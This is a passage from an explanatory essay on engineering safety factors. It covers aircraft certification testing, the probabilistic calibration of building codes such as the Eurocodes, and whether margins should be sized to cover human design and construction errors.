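The mistake makes a design about 400 times as likely to fail, yet most aircraft with the mistake would never have failed in service. Underestimating the stress by 25 percent introduces an error factor of 1.33, but cautious material values provide a hidden reserve of about 1.19, so the average realised safety factor is still 1.4 × 1.19 ÷ 1.33, or about 1.25. In the simulation, only one aircraft in a thousand ever meets its limit load, and even that load would usually not break the part.

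The tests are much harsher than service. At the ultimate load, which is 1.4 times the limit load, a part with a realised factor of 1.25 should break. Of the 100 flawed designs, 98 failed the first stage and one more failed the second. If the designers had tested only up to the limit load, most of the flawed parts would have passed. The safety factor therefore keeps a flawed part from failing in service and also sets a test load high enough to expose the flaw.

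Testing matters more when the mistake is larger. When Matsumura and colleagues reduced the mistake to 10 percent, many flawed designs passed the tests, but their failure probability was around 1 in 100 million. With a mistake of 30 percent, the failure probability before testing rose to around 1 in 10,000, and the tests caught all or nearly all of the flawed designs.

The first stage of testing also rejected 262 of the 900 designs without the large mistake, and a real manufacturer would have had to redesign those parts. The simulation contains only a mistake in the stress calculation, which a strength test is well suited to finding.

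The test does not reveal a mistake in the load, however, because the test load comes from the same calculation as the design load. If the true limit load is 20 percent higher than calculated, a part built to withstand 1.5 times the calculated load will still pass a test at that load, but its actual safety factor is 1.25. The load error also cancels out of the certification test in the equations of Acar and colleagues.

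The margin is often the only protection against an underestimated load until the aircraft flies. On the first flight of the Space Shuttle, the pressure wave from the ignition of the solid rocket boosters had a higher frequency than engineers had expected, and it matched one of the orbiter's natural bending frequencies. Inspectors later found a buckled strut near the nose, but the crew returned safely. Zipay and colleagues list this flight among the cases in which loads exceeded the limit, which is the first thing the factor is supposed to cover. But the load exceeded the limit because a prediction was wrong. The structure responds the same way whether an unexpected load comes from a storm or a calculation error, so a factor that covers one also covers the other.

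### How far the two sides disagree

A safety factor can prevent failures caused by mistakes, even though no engineer should plan on it. This distinction resolves most of the disagreement. Zipay and colleagues are writing rules for engineers, who should not use the margin to excuse a poor analysis, while the Florida researchers calculate what happens to structures that contain errors.

The simulations don't fit the suggestion that the factor covers a wrong analysis only by luck. Whether a particular mistake is small enough to be covered is a matter of luck, but across many designs the factor quite regularly prevents failures from moderate mistakes. Zipay and colleagues are right that it cannot make up for every bad design.

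The two sides largely agree that engineers should improve analysis and testing before they enlarge the factor to cover mistakes. Acar and colleagues rank reducing errors above certification testing, and certification testing above a larger safety factor. In his doctoral dissertation, *Aircraft Structural Safety*, Acar concludes that certification tests cannot match even a small reduction in errors. These rankings support the shared view, although they depend on the errors assumed.

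Weight is the main reason to keep the factor low, although lowering it saves less than one might expect. Zipay and colleagues use a formula, based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the factor raised to the power 0.604. They calculate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4 percent of the structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saves 10.5 percent. If the formula also holds for higher factors, going from 1.5 to 2.0 would add about 19 percent.

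Zipay and colleagues think a lower factor saves too little weight to justify the added risk. Their simplest model assumes that loads follow a bell curve and that every aircraft breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations out on the curve, a factor of 1.5 puts the ultimate load at 4.5 standard deviations and a factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2. Lowering the factor to 1.4 then raises the chance of a load that breaks the aircraft from about 3 in a million to about 13 in a million and reduces weight by 4 percent. The model leaves out errors in the analysis, so it does not count the protection against those errors that would also be lost.

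They equally oppose adding margin without a specific reason. They want engineers to stop routinely using arbitrary "uncertainty factors", because weight is hard to remove once it is in a design. Removing it cost about $10,000 a pound on Apollo and $50,000 a pound on the Shuttle.

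## Probability-based building codes: calibrating margins with human error left out

The first safety factors in building codes, like those in the aircraft rules, came from experience. Since the 1960s, the committees that write the codes have increasingly used probability theory, which leaves out human error. But they mostly adjusted the new factors to give about as much safety as the old ones, so any protection the old factors gave against human error may have survived.

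### The British factor for reinforcing steel

Nineteenth-century building codes used a single safety factor. According to Teichgräber's *On the edge of structural code development* (2024), different codes recommended different values, and committees adjusted them over time until society accepted the level of safety.

In Britain, the safety factor for the steel bars in reinforced concrete was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939 the war made steel scarce, so the British Standards Institution lowered the factor to 1.8 where a member was in direct tension and to 1.6 where it was in bending. Engineers still considered these lower values reasonable once peace returned, and they settled on 1.7 for both.

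Experience of this kind can show that a factor was large enough, but not how much smaller it could safely have been. A. N. Beal, a structural engineer at the Thomason Partnership, compares reducing the factors in codes to "tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff", where the first steps are safe but further steps become dangerous at some point.

### From one factor to several

As the earlier comparison of dead and live loads showed, a single factor gives uneven protection, because engineers know some loads much better than others. Partial factors deal with this by giving each load its own factor. The American concrete code of 1977 required for bending that

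0.9 × resistance ≥ 1.4 × dead load + 1.7 × live load.

The beam needs 1.56 times as much resistance as load if it carries only dead load, 1.89 times if it carries only live load, and 1.72 times if the two loads are equal.

Partial factors also help when one load counteracts another. In the earlier example of wind pulling up the edge of a structure, a 20 percent increase in the wind load used up a safety factor of 2. For such cases, the National Bureau of Standards proposed a check in its 1980 report that multiplies the dead load by 0.9 and the wind load by 1.3. The compression is then 360 pounds per square inch and the tension 650, which leaves a net tension of 290. The material can take only 200, so the design fails the check.

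Committees chose the first partial factors more or less by subjective judgment, not from probability theory, according to the National Bureau of Standards. The British concrete code of the time gave "acceptable probabilities" of failure as the purpose of design, but *Correspondence on shear strength* (1975) points out that the code never defined one. A British panel wrote in *Code Servicing Panel on Rationalisation of y-Factors* (1979) that much research was still needed to put partial factors on a consistent and logical basis.

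Engineers could have dropped the factors and calculated a failure probability for each building, but they considered this too complicated for everyday practice. Instead, researchers do the probability calculations once, when they calibrate the code, and designers use only the resulting factors.

### Calibration step by step

Report 63 (1977) from CIRIA, a British construction research association, set out a framework for calibrating partial factors. The British codes for concrete and for bridges later adopted a simplified version. National Bureau of Standards Special Publication 577, the American report of 1980, follows four steps.

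1. Choose typical designs. The researchers took beams, columns, walls and connections in steel, concrete, aluminium, masonry and timber, each just strong enough to satisfy the codes of 1979, and varied the ratio of live, snow or wind load to dead load.
2. Compute the reliability index of each design from the statistics on loads and resistances.
3. Set a target. The researchers chose an index of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. These values matched average practice.
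4. Fit the factors so that new designs come close to the target. For dead and live load, the result was 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load. The committees for each material could then choose their own resistance factors.

The indices from the second step varied widely. The table gives some of those for dead and live load.

| Member designed to the codes of 1979 | Reliability index |
|---|---|
| Brick wall in compression, with inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
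| The same wall with uninspected workmanship | 4.7 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | 3.6 |
| Steel beam supporting a large floor area | 3.1 |
| Steel tension member | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam in shear, with minimum stirrups | 2.0 |

A reliability index of 2.0 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 44 over fifty years, and an index of 7.4 to about 1 in 15 trillion, but neither is believable as an actual failure rate.

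The researchers also found lower indices for wind and earthquakes than for other loads. They suggested that the difference might be only apparent, because the calculation ignores the load shared by cladding and neighbouring members. They kept the lower targets and left the profession to justify or remove the difference.

Individual factors follow from the target by a formula that Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, gives for variables that follow a bell curve. The designer must use a "design value" for each load and strength:

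design value = mean × (1 − α × β × V).

Here β is the target index and V is the relative scatter. The sensitivity factor α measures how much this variable contributes to the total uncertainty, and it is positive for strengths and negative for loads. For a strength, the partial factor is the characteristic value divided by the design value. The characteristic value is set low enough that about 95 percent of the material exceeds it.

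For a target reliability index of 3.8, a material with a scatter of 0.10 and a sensitivity factor α of 0.8 has a characteristic value of 0.836 times the mean and a design value of 0.696 times the mean. Dividing the first by the second gives a partial factor of 1.20. For a live load with a scatter of 0.25 and an α of −0.7, the design value is 1.67 times the mean, so the partial factor is 1.67 if the code specifies the load by its mean. The formula includes the target, scatter and sensitivity, but has no term for human errors such as misreading a drawing.

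The factors in the Eurocodes, the common European structural codes, also came largely from earlier practice. Neocleous, Pilakoutas and Waldron (2004), in *Structural safety uncertainties in codes of practice for reinforced concrete*, report that the committee calibrated them to historical and empirical design methods, then amended some using reliability theory. The factors in the British concrete code were also said to be calibrated to earlier practice, but Neocleous and colleagues note a lack of published records of how they were set.

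The overall safety factor for reinforcing steel has stayed similar. The Eurocodes divide the strength of the bars by 1.15 and multiply dead loads by 1.35 and live loads by 1.5. Together these give an overall factor between 1.55 and 1.73, depending on the mix of loads, compared with 1.7 in Britain after the war.

### Different countries, different targets

*Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) reports that codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970. By about 1985, researchers and committees had published reliability indices of 3.0 for the United States, over 4 for Britain (in CIRIA's report), 4.2 for Scandinavia and 4.7 for Germany.

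Part of this spread arises because the American index covers fifty years, while the Scandinavian and German ones cover a single year. If failures in different years are independent, the chance of failure in one year is about a fiftieth of the chance over fifty years, so the American 3.0 is equivalent to a one-year index of about 4.0. Even after this conversion, the German target allows only about a twentieth of the American failure probability.

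EN 1990, the Eurocode for the basis of design, adopted the German value. Its target reliability index for ordinary buildings is 3.8 over fifty years, which is equivalent to 4.7 over one year. The fifty-year target rises to 4.3 where a failure would have serious consequences and falls to 3.3 where the consequences would be small.

A target can also come from economics. Vrouwenvelder gives a simplified version in which the expected cost of a structure is

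C₀ + C₁ × X + n × C_f × P, with P = e^(−X ÷ a).

The combined cost of strength and expected failures is lowest when the yearly failure probability P equals a × C₁ ÷ (n × C_f), where C₁ is the price of a unit of strength, n is the number of years, C_f is the cost of a failure, and a sets how quickly P falls as strength increases. Structures should therefore be safer when strength is cheap or failure is expensive.

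The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international expert group, used cost-benefit analysis of this kind. *Target Reliability*, a chapter of its model code, recommends one-year reliability indices from 3.1, for minor consequences and expensive safety measures, to 4.7, for large consequences and cheap ones. For the most common design situation it recommends 4.2, which allows about ten times the failure probability of the European target. JCSS adds that the targets are compatible with calibration studies, so economics has not fully replaced earlier practice.

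A committee that sets an economic target must put a price on human life, and one that sets a target based on safety alone must decide how many deaths are acceptable. A committee can avoid both decisions by matching an older code. A European concrete committee once drew up targets that depended on the number of people in danger, but left them out of its 1990 model code because they seemed too sensitive.

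### Where the codes leave mistakes out

The JCSS targets apply to structures "as designed (not as built)" and explicitly exclude failures from human error or ignorance. The failure probabilities are conditional on assumptions about quality assurance, such as the supervision of design and construction, which is supposed to avoid gross errors.

Other standards separate safety margins from controls on human error in a similar way. ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, shares the JCSS table of reliability targets. EN 1990 lists partial factors and measures against gross human errors as separate means of reaching the required reliability. Vrouwenvelder includes design errors, construction errors, misuse and miscommunication among the foreseeable hazards to a structure, but writes that quality assurance and reliability analysis have so far lived "a separate life". He adds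 that research on human reliability is still far from any meaningful interaction with structural reliability analysis.

The exclusion also affects the calculations. Neocleous and colleagues simulated 48 configurations of a reinforced concrete beam, varying the dimensions at random within the permitted tolerances. They cut off the ends of the distributions to avoid impossible values, "such as values that may result from human errors". For beams designed to the British code, the yearly probability of a shear failure ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion trillion. If even one beam design in a billion contained a fatal mistake, mistakes would cause practically all the failures among the safest of these beams.

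Some careless work does get into the statistics. The brick walls in the American calibration averaged 5.3 times their nominal strength if an inspector had checked the workmanship and 3.2 times if not. The researchers treated this as a difference between two kinds of wall, although much of it presumably comes from the bricklayers. Mistakes common enough for a laboratory to measure can therefore enter a calibration as variability, but a rare mistake in the calculations cannot.

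The economic formula gives the best argument for leaving mistakes out, but the argument holds only for mistakes that extra strength would not help, such as the unfastened hook. If mistakes add a fixed amount to the yearly failure probability, however strong the structure is, they make every design more expensive by the same amount, and the cheapest choice of X does not change. A committee could then ignore them when it sets the factors and leave them to the checkers. Extra strength does prevent some failures from other mistakes, as the simulations of aircraft parts showed. For these mistakes, the added probability falls as X rises, so the best X is higher than the formula gives. How much higher depends on how common and how large the mistakes are, which is the subject of the proposals to put errors back into the calculation.

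### Protection inherited from the old factors

A committee that copied the old factors might still have allowed enough margin for mistakes. Engineers made mistakes throughout the decades when committees were adjusting those factors, and a committee would presumably have raised any factor that led to too many collapses, whatever their cause. The factors that remained were therefore large enough to cover the mistakes of their time as well as variability. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics* partly supports this, since it describes the coefficients in older codes as covering all uncertainties or lack of knowledge about the quantities in the calculation. A new code that produces equally strong structures gives the same protection, even though its theory leaves out mistakes.

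The last step of the argument is sound if the calibration reproduces the old strength. An index that ignores mistakes is too optimistic, but the committee can still use it to compare old and new designs, just as a scale that always reads five pounds too low can still show that two crates weigh the same. If the committee used the same statistics for both codes, a steel beam with an index of 3.0 under both is about equally strong under both and can survive the same mistakes.

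But a committee does not have to preserve the old strength. The old American concrete code had load factors of 1.4 for dead load and 1.7 for live load, and the new factors are 1.2 and 1.6. When the two loads are equal, the sum of the factors drops from 3.1 to 2.8. With unchanged nominal loads, a beam would have kept its strength only if the concrete committee had lowered the resistance factor from 0.9 to about 0.81.

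It is harder to show that the old factors were the right size to cover mistakes. The British steel factor, which was cut from 2.0 to 1.6 in wartime, provides a rough test. Suppose a concrete member in bending has no hidden reserve and contains a mistake with an error factor of 1.8. With a safety factor of 2.0, its realised factor is 1.11 and it stands. With a safety factor of 1.6, its realised factor is 0.89 and it fails at its full design load. The cut must therefore have removed protection against some mistakes, yet the factor never returned to 2.0.

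Perhaps mistakes of this size were rare, or hidden reserves absorbed them. The members may seldom have carried their full load, or some may have failed without anyone connecting the failure to the lower factor. Engineers found the lower factors reasonable, which suggests that 2.0 was more than society demanded, but we can't tell from this which explanation is right or what the remaining 1.7 was protecting against.

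The main difficulty for the inheritance argument is that old practice also contained reserves unrelated to mistakes. A good safety record depends on the total strength of the structures, which can be divided in many ways. Suppose a beam has a safety factor of 1.7 and a hidden reserve of 1.2, for a total of 2.04, and variability and model error require 1.6. The remaining factor of about 1.28 might be protection against mistakes, but it might equally be caution about unmeasured loads, or custom.

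The American indices look more like products of custom. With a combined scatter of about 0.2, which is typical of masonry, each unit of the index corresponds to about 22 percent in strength. The inspected brick wall, at 7.4, could lose more than half its strength and still reach the target of 3.0. The concrete beam in shear, at 2.0, was below the target. Uninspected walls had a much smaller surplus than inspected walls, whereas one would expect them to have the largest if committees had sized the surplus to cover mistakes.

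The surplus in the brick wall would still protect it against mistakes, whatever the reason for the surplus. But if nobody has recorded what a reserve is for, a later committee may reasonably decide that it is unnecessary. In 1997 the British concrete code lowered the partial factor for reinforcing steel from 1.15 to 1.05, mainly because the bars used in Britain were much stronger than the code assumed. This reduced the required steel by almost 9 percent. Neocleous and colleagues found that the new factor generally met the target for real bars, but that the failure probability could be high for bars that only just complied with the standard. They would have preferred to raise the assumed strength of the steel instead. The committee had good evidence about the strength of the bars, but the surplus could also have absorbed design mistakes, a benefit that reliability calculations do not include.

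### The reliability the Eurocodes deliver

Recent studies disagree about whether the Eurocodes meet their own reliability target on average. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, computed the reliability index for 810 design cases and weighted the cases by how common they are. The new version of EN 1990 offers three rules for combining loads, and each country chooses one. The average fifty-year indices under the three rules were 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, all below the target of 3.8. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) finds averages that generally exceed the target.

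Whether the Eurocodes meet their targets depends partly on which hidden reserves researchers count. In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (2025), Formichi, Landi and Croce found that the official wind and snow maps of several European countries overstate the loads. The Eurocodes met their targets when the researchers counted this excess as part of the margin. Without it, the partial factors seemed to need an increase, which the researchers consider unjustified.

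The studies agree that the scatter is large. Köhler and colleagues found reliability indices from 2.4 to 4.5 under the rule with the highest average, which correspond to notional failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 300,000. The 2025 study also finds that a non-negligible share of designs falls below the target.

Countries have used all three rules for roughly twenty years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of them has led to more failures. This record is reassuring about overall safety but is a weak test of the differences between the rules. Lowering the reliability index from 3.74 to 3.48 raises the fifty-year failure probability from about 9 to about 25 in 100,000. Among 100,000 structures, that would mean about six additional failures in twenty years, an increase that failures from mistakes could easily hide.

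To reduce the scatter in the reliability index, Köhler and colleagues tried calibrating a separate factor for each type of load. They lowered the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19 and replaced the common factor of 1.5 for variable loads with 1.60 for people and goods, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The standard deviation of the index fell from 0.46 to 0.24. They regard these numbers as preliminary and see the uneven reliability of present designs mainly as a waste of material.

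More uniform reliability can, however, reduce protection against mistakes. Suppose two members each have a scatter in resistance of 0.12. One carries only dead load, with a scatter of 0.10, and the other carries only live load, with a scatter of 0.25. To reach a reliability index of 3.8, the first needs a mean resistance 1.81 times its mean load, and the second needs 2.87 times. If a mistake halves the strength of each, the ratio falls to 0.9 in the first member, which collapses under its own weight, and to 1.43 in the second, which will probably stand for some time. If both had been designed to the older single ratio of 2.5, each would still have a ratio of 1.25 after the mistake.

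A perfectly calibrated code thus gives the least protection against mistakes to structures whose loads engineers think they know best. The Quebec Bridge was one of these structures, because most of the load it carried was its own weight.

JCSS recommends a somewhat higher target where loads and strengths both vary little, because extra safety costs little in those cases. Raising the one-year target index from 4.2 to 4.4 would strengthen the member carrying only dead load by about 3 percent.

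## The proposal to size safety factors for gross errors

Since the 1970s, several researchers have tried to account for human error in the probability calculations behind the codes. If they could estimate how often errors occur and how much strength each one removes, a code committee could calibrate safety factors for errors as it already does for high winds and weak steel.

Nowak (1979), in *Effect of Human Error on Structural Safety*, extended the usual probabilistic model of a building to include the extra risk of failure from gross errors. He considered four ways of controlling them: checking the work, loading the finished structure to test its strength, raising the safety factors in the code, and designing so as to prevent errors. He found that gross errors vary so much in number and size that engineers do best to deal with them one at a time. This result is awkward for the proposal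 because a code's safety factor applies to every structure and every kind of mistake.

### Scatter or a separate event

The simplest way to include mistakes is to treat them as more scatter. According to the review *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), the engineer Rackwitz did roughly this by adding errors to the existing reliability model as further random effects. Bosshard objected that a mistake can change how the structure behaves as well as the numbers in the calculation. Thoft-Christensen similarly regards a gross error as a separate event that changes which model applies, not as an extreme value of an ordinary load or strength.

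The choice makes a large difference to the result. The earlier member, whose mean resistance is 2.5 times its mean load, has a failure probability of about 4 in 100,000. If 1 percent of designs contain a mistake with an error factor of 2, treating the mistakes as extra scatter in all the designs roughly doubles the failure probability, to 9 in 100,000. Calculating the flawed designs separately gives a total of about 170 in 100,000.

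Ren and colleagues credit Nowak with a more flexible scheme, in which the researcher chooses a method to suit the mistake. She can change the distribution of a load or strength, add a variable, alter the equation that defines failure, or add an equation for a way of failing that the designer overlooked. The last method requires her to know what the designer overlooked.

### The example with mistakes

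To calculate the flawed designs separately, divide the ratio of resistance to load by the error factor before taking the logarithm:

reliability index = ln(2.5 ÷ error factor) ÷ 0.233.

With an error factor of 2, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the index to 0.96, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.17. The table compares this result with those for other error factors and for a stronger member whose ratio is 3.0.

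| Error factor | Failure probability at a ratio of 2.5 | Failure probability at a ratio of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mistake) | 0.00004 | 0.000001 |
| 1.3 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.9985 | 0.986 |

If 1 percent of designs contain a mistake with an error factor of 2, the total failure probability at a ratio of 2.5 is

0.01 × 0.17 + 0.99 × 0.00004, or about 0.0017.

The flawed designs cause more than 97 percent of these failures. In this illustration, adding 20 percent more strength by raising the ratio from 2.5 to 3.0 cuts the total to about 0.0004, while halving the number of mistakes and leaving the ratio at 2.5 cuts it only to about 0.0009.

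The result reverses if the mistakes are larger. With an error factor of 5, the total risk is 0.0100 at a ratio of 2.5 and 0.0099 at a ratio of 3.0, so the extra strength barely reduces it, whereas halving the number of mistakes halves it. The two measures are equally effective at an error factor of about 2.7. These figures are illustrative, and the 1 percent is not an estimate of how many real designs are flawed. But the break-even point doesn't depend much on that percentage, as long as mistakes cause most of the failures.

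Real mistakes can have error factors above or below 2.7. In one of Thoft-Christensen's examples, a builder uses a common structural steel instead of a stronger grade, which lowers the mean strength from 380 to 280 newtons per square millimetre, an error factor of 1.36. In his calculation the intended ratio is 1.65, and the mistake raises the failure probability from 0.0013 to 0.16. With the ratio of 2.5 and the scatters used here, the same mistake would give a failure probability of 0.004.

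He also lists 20-millimetre reinforcing bars used in place of 40-millimetre ones. The thinner bars have a quarter of the steel, so the error factor is about 4 for a member that relies on them in tension. An engineer who reads kilograms as newtons underestimates the load almost tenfold. No reasonable safety factor covers either mistake. But a checker is presumably more likely to notice a column sized for a tenth of its load than a beam made of slightly weaker steel. Checking would then be useful against large mistakes, with margin covering the small ones that are hard to see.

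### One number or two

Ditlevsen (1983), in *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety*, argues against combining gross errors and scatter in a single figure. He wants engineers to describe a structure's safety with two numbers, the notional failure probability and some measure of how prone the structure is to failure from gross errors. He was responding to proposals to merge calculated probabilities with judgments about gross errors, for instance by using fuzzy sets, which represent vague statements such as "fairly likely" mathematically.

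One reason to keep the probabilities separate is that engineers can reduce mistakes. Ren and colleagues describe an argument by Torng and Thacker that people can reduce human error, but not the scatter in loads and materials, which is part of a physical process. A designer who sees only a combined probability of 0.0017 can't tell whether the project needs thicker steel or a more careful checker.

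Ditlevsen also wants designers to treat the two numbers as independent variables when they look for the best design. An engineer can strengthen a beam without checking the drawings, or check the drawings without strengthening the beam, but the effects of the two are not independent. Raising the ratio from 2.5 to 3.0 improves the first number and also cuts the failure probability of a design with an error factor of 2 from 0.17 to 0.04. A designer who chose the strength by looking only at the first number would miss this second benefit, which is the reason for sizing safety factors with mistakes in mind.

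The second number is also hard to obtain. Ellingwood's 1987 review, *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, concludes that any meaningful attempt to reduce failure rates must deal with errors, and explains why they are difficult to treat in a code. The example above shows part of the difficulty, because it depends on the share of designs that are flawed and the size of the mistakes. Both presumably differ between design offices, but a code normally gives careful and careless offices the same factor. A committee could write special factors for error-prone work, but this would make the code longer, and Thoft-Christensen warns that engineers are more likely to misread more complex codes.

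Melchers and Stewart tried to measure error rates directly. According to Ren and colleagues, Melchers surveyed 423 engineering students on three basic tasks: looking up values in tables, doing calculations and ranking numbers. In a later survey of 25 small design tasks, Stewart found an average error rate of 1.63 percent per task. At that rate, if errors are independent, a design made up of 100 such tasks has about an 80 percent chance of containing at least one error before anyone checks it. Presumably, most of these errors are harmless or the designer catches them. Melchers also found that more complex tasks have higher error rates, so a single average will not suit every design.

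Melchers and Stewart used the measured rates to simulate the design of a whole member, step by step, and Stewart later gave each error a size as well as a probability. More recent models include the conditions that produce mistakes, such as poor planning that makes a task needlessly hard. *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) used surveys in the Dutch construction sector and structured expert judgment to estimate how much such conditions affect the chance of an error.

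Models can also account for what people do after the design is finished. For a bridge, the enforcement of weight limits affects the heaviest truck that crosses it, and the enforcement of material standards affects the weakest steel in it. Modeling these effects could make predictions for existing structures more realistic. None of this work has yet produced a number that a committee could use as a partial factor for mistakes.

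### Critics who say that factors do not address error

*Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors*, a 2021 conference paper by German engineers, claims that human error is "due to its very nature, not covered by safety factors". BVPI, the German association of checking engineers, is one of the organisations behind the paper and has an interest in more checking. The claim is correct about how committees derive modern factors, but it is too strong as a claim about structures, because at a ratio of 2.5 about 83 of every 100 designs with an error factor of 2 would survive.

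Thorburn and MacArthur make a narrower complaint, that the attention paid to partial factors disguises the real risk. This could be true even if the factors prevent many failures. Allen, quoted by Ren and colleagues, accepts that safety factors help but calls them "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". This could also be true of the failures that happen without being true of mistakes in general. Ren and colleagues take a middle position, writing that a high enough margin can partly cover the effects of errors but does not control how often errors occur or how large they are.

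The critics have a better case when the designer has misunderstood how the structure can fail. Thoft-Christensen separates failures in modes the designer considered from failures in modes she did not. If she overestimates how much bending a beam can take, a larger factor on bending strength directly compensates for the error. But if she doesn't realise that the beam can buckle sideways, a larger factor on bending may lead her to choose a deeper beam that is no better at resisting sideways buckling.

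Such misunderstandings seem to be common among failures. Thoft-Christensen cites a study of 120 building failures, about half of which happened mainly because the people responsible did not understand the relevant design concepts, such as sideways buckling. Many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error of some kind. Ren and colleagues are somewhat cautious about these figures because construction investigators often stop once they find someone's mistake, without asking what led to it.

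### Sixteen engineers and one building

Engineers' answers to the same problem can differ widely without anyone making an obvious blunder. In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015) asked 16 Swedish structural engineers to check the structure of the same five-storey concrete building, work out how the loads travel down through it, and calculate its stability. The task was relatively well defined, but the highest answer for the load on one column was three times the lowest. The answers for the forces that keep the building stable varied even more.

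Whether a safety factor could absorb this depends on which engineer was right. If the true load is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest answers, the lowest is too low by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.7. With a ratio of 2.5, a column designed for the lowest answer then has a failure probability of about 6 percent. If the highest answer is right, the error factor is 3 and that column will probably fail. If the lowest is right, the other 15 columns are safe but more expensive than necessary.

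We can also estimate the scatter for the whole group. Sixteen values from a bell curve typically span about 3.5 standard deviations, so a threefold range suggests a scatter of roughly 31 percent between engineers. That is more than the 25 percent the American code researchers used for live load. Since these differences affect every design, not just a few, we can reasonably treat them as scatter. The combined scatter in the example then rises from 0.233 to 0.39, and the failure probability rises from 4 in 100,000 to about 9 in 1,000. To return to the original probability, the ratio of resistance to load would have to be about 4.6.

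A safety factor can absorb the typical differences between engineers' answers but not the largest ones. An engineer whose answer is one standard deviation too low has an error factor of about 1.36, the same as for using the wrong grade of steel. This estimate of the scatter is rough because it comes from the two extreme answers for a single column and assumes that the answers centre on the true load. The task was also a preliminary design, and detailed work might remove some of the differences.

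The Swedish researchers call such differences "engineering modelling uncertainty" and divide them into a part from the engineer's model of the structure and a part from the loads. They place this category between model error and gross error. They find that it has a large effect on safety, and they emphasise that engineers should write down and communicate all their assumptions, including those that seem obvious. This costs far less than building every column to carry 4.6 times its load, and it lets a checker challenge the assumptions.

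The results also suggest a way to measure error factors for ordinary design work, which a committee would need to size a safety factor for them. Bürge and Schneider (1994), in *Variability in Professional Design*, had earlier asked 32 experienced engineers to analyse a relatively simple structure and size its reinforcement, to study how much the results varied. Exercises like these measure everyday disagreement between engineers well, but with a few dozen participants they will usually miss a mistake that occurs in one design in a thousand.

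### Extra strength or a second engineer

Even where extra strength protects against errors, the owner might prevent more failures by spending the money on checking instead. Extra strength requires more material in every structure, including the great majority that contain no serious mistake. Checking also takes time on every project, and it finds only some of the errors.

Thoft-Christensen compares the costs in a simple model where a structure's price is proportional to its mean strength and a failure costs 20 times that price. Gross errors weaken some structures. He looks for the mean strength with the lowest expected total cost, which is the price plus the expected cost of failure. If fewer than 2 percent of structures contain a gross error, the best strength is nearly the same as without errors. If 5 percent do, moderate errors raise the best strength markedly, but ignoring them in design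 raises the total cost by at most 15 percent. Thoft-Christensen concludes that, at least with these assumptions, gross errors should not influence the choice of partial factors. He thinks engineers can often decide how much to spend on controlling errors without considering the partial factors.

However, a cost that changes by 15 percent is hard to call insensitive. His figures give this difference if 5 percent of structures lose 40 percent of their strength, an error factor of about 1.7. The cheapest design is then about 30 percent stronger than the one that ignores mistakes. His model therefore supports a larger safety factor when mistakes are frequent and moderate, if the only choice is how strong to make the structure.

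The case for leaving the safety factor alone is much stronger when checking is an option. For the same mistake, the extra strength reduces the total cost by about 13 percent. Halving the number of mistakes while keeping the original strength reduces it by about 19 percent, before paying for the checks. Checking that halved the mistakes would therefore be the better choice if it cost less than about 9 percent of the price of the structure. Adding the best amount of extra strength after that would save only about another 2 percent, because a margin for mistakes is worth less when fewer mistakes remain.

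It is uncertain how many errors checking can remove. If each check finds 70 percent of the remaining errors, one check leaves 30 percent of the original errors, two leave 9 percent and three leave about 3 percent, so later checks find fewer errors for the same effort. According to Ren and colleagues, Nowak calculated that one or two checks are optimal when the cost of checking is included. Stewart and Melchers found in simulations that two checks were usually enough to make a design as reliable as one without errors. De Haan found a smaller benefit in a simulation of beam design, where adding normal supervision to the designer's own checking reduced the failure probability by a factor of about 2.4.

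The 70 percent calculation assumes that each check is independent of the last. A second engineer who learned from the same textbooks may share the first one's misunderstanding, and at Quebec nobody questioned the consulting engineer's approval. Checks on paper also can't find mistakes made later on site. Stewart's simulations of design and construction suggest that checking works well for design errors, but that site inspection is inadequate for construction errors, which caused most of the loss of safety. A margin is therefore easier to justify for moderate construction mistakes than for mistakes in the calculations.

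A larger factor has another drawback that Thoft-Christensen's model leaves out. The German critics point out that safety factors can make it impossible to verify that an existing structure, perhaps centuries old, is safe enough. If a committee raised a factor to cover mistakes in new designs, owners might have to strengthen or demolish old buildings that had stood without trouble. The critics add that factors can shift market shares between materials, and that some people use them to keep certain materials off the market. An allowance for mistakes would be especially open to this kind of lobbying because there is so little data on which to base it.

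### Whether margin makes designers careless

A larger margin could also cause some of the mistakes it is supposed to cover, if designers take less care because they know about it. Thoft-Christensen observes that high safety factors, combined with engineers' limited knowledge of how structures really behave, can lead to the belief that absolute safety is possible, and he says that some engineers still believe this. He does not show that they make more mistakes as a result.

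Cooper's decision to keep building the overweight Quebec Bridge and the spacecraft designers' habit of skipping tests for parts with a safety factor of 2.0 provide some evidence that margin makes engineers less careful. But in both cases engineers knowingly used margin in place of a correction or a test, which is not quite the same as carelessness. The cases also don't show how common such behaviour is, or whether these engineers would have been more careful with a smaller factor.

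We can calculate how much more careless designers would have to become for a larger margin to do harm. In the example where 1 percent of designs have an error factor of 2, raising the ratio from 2.5 to 3.0 reduces the failure probability as long as the share of flawed designs stays below about 4.2 percent. With an error factor of 5, an increase in that share from 1 percent to 1.02 percent would be enough to cancel the benefit. Carelessness is therefore a serious objection to a larger factor mainly when the mistakes are too large for the factor to cover.

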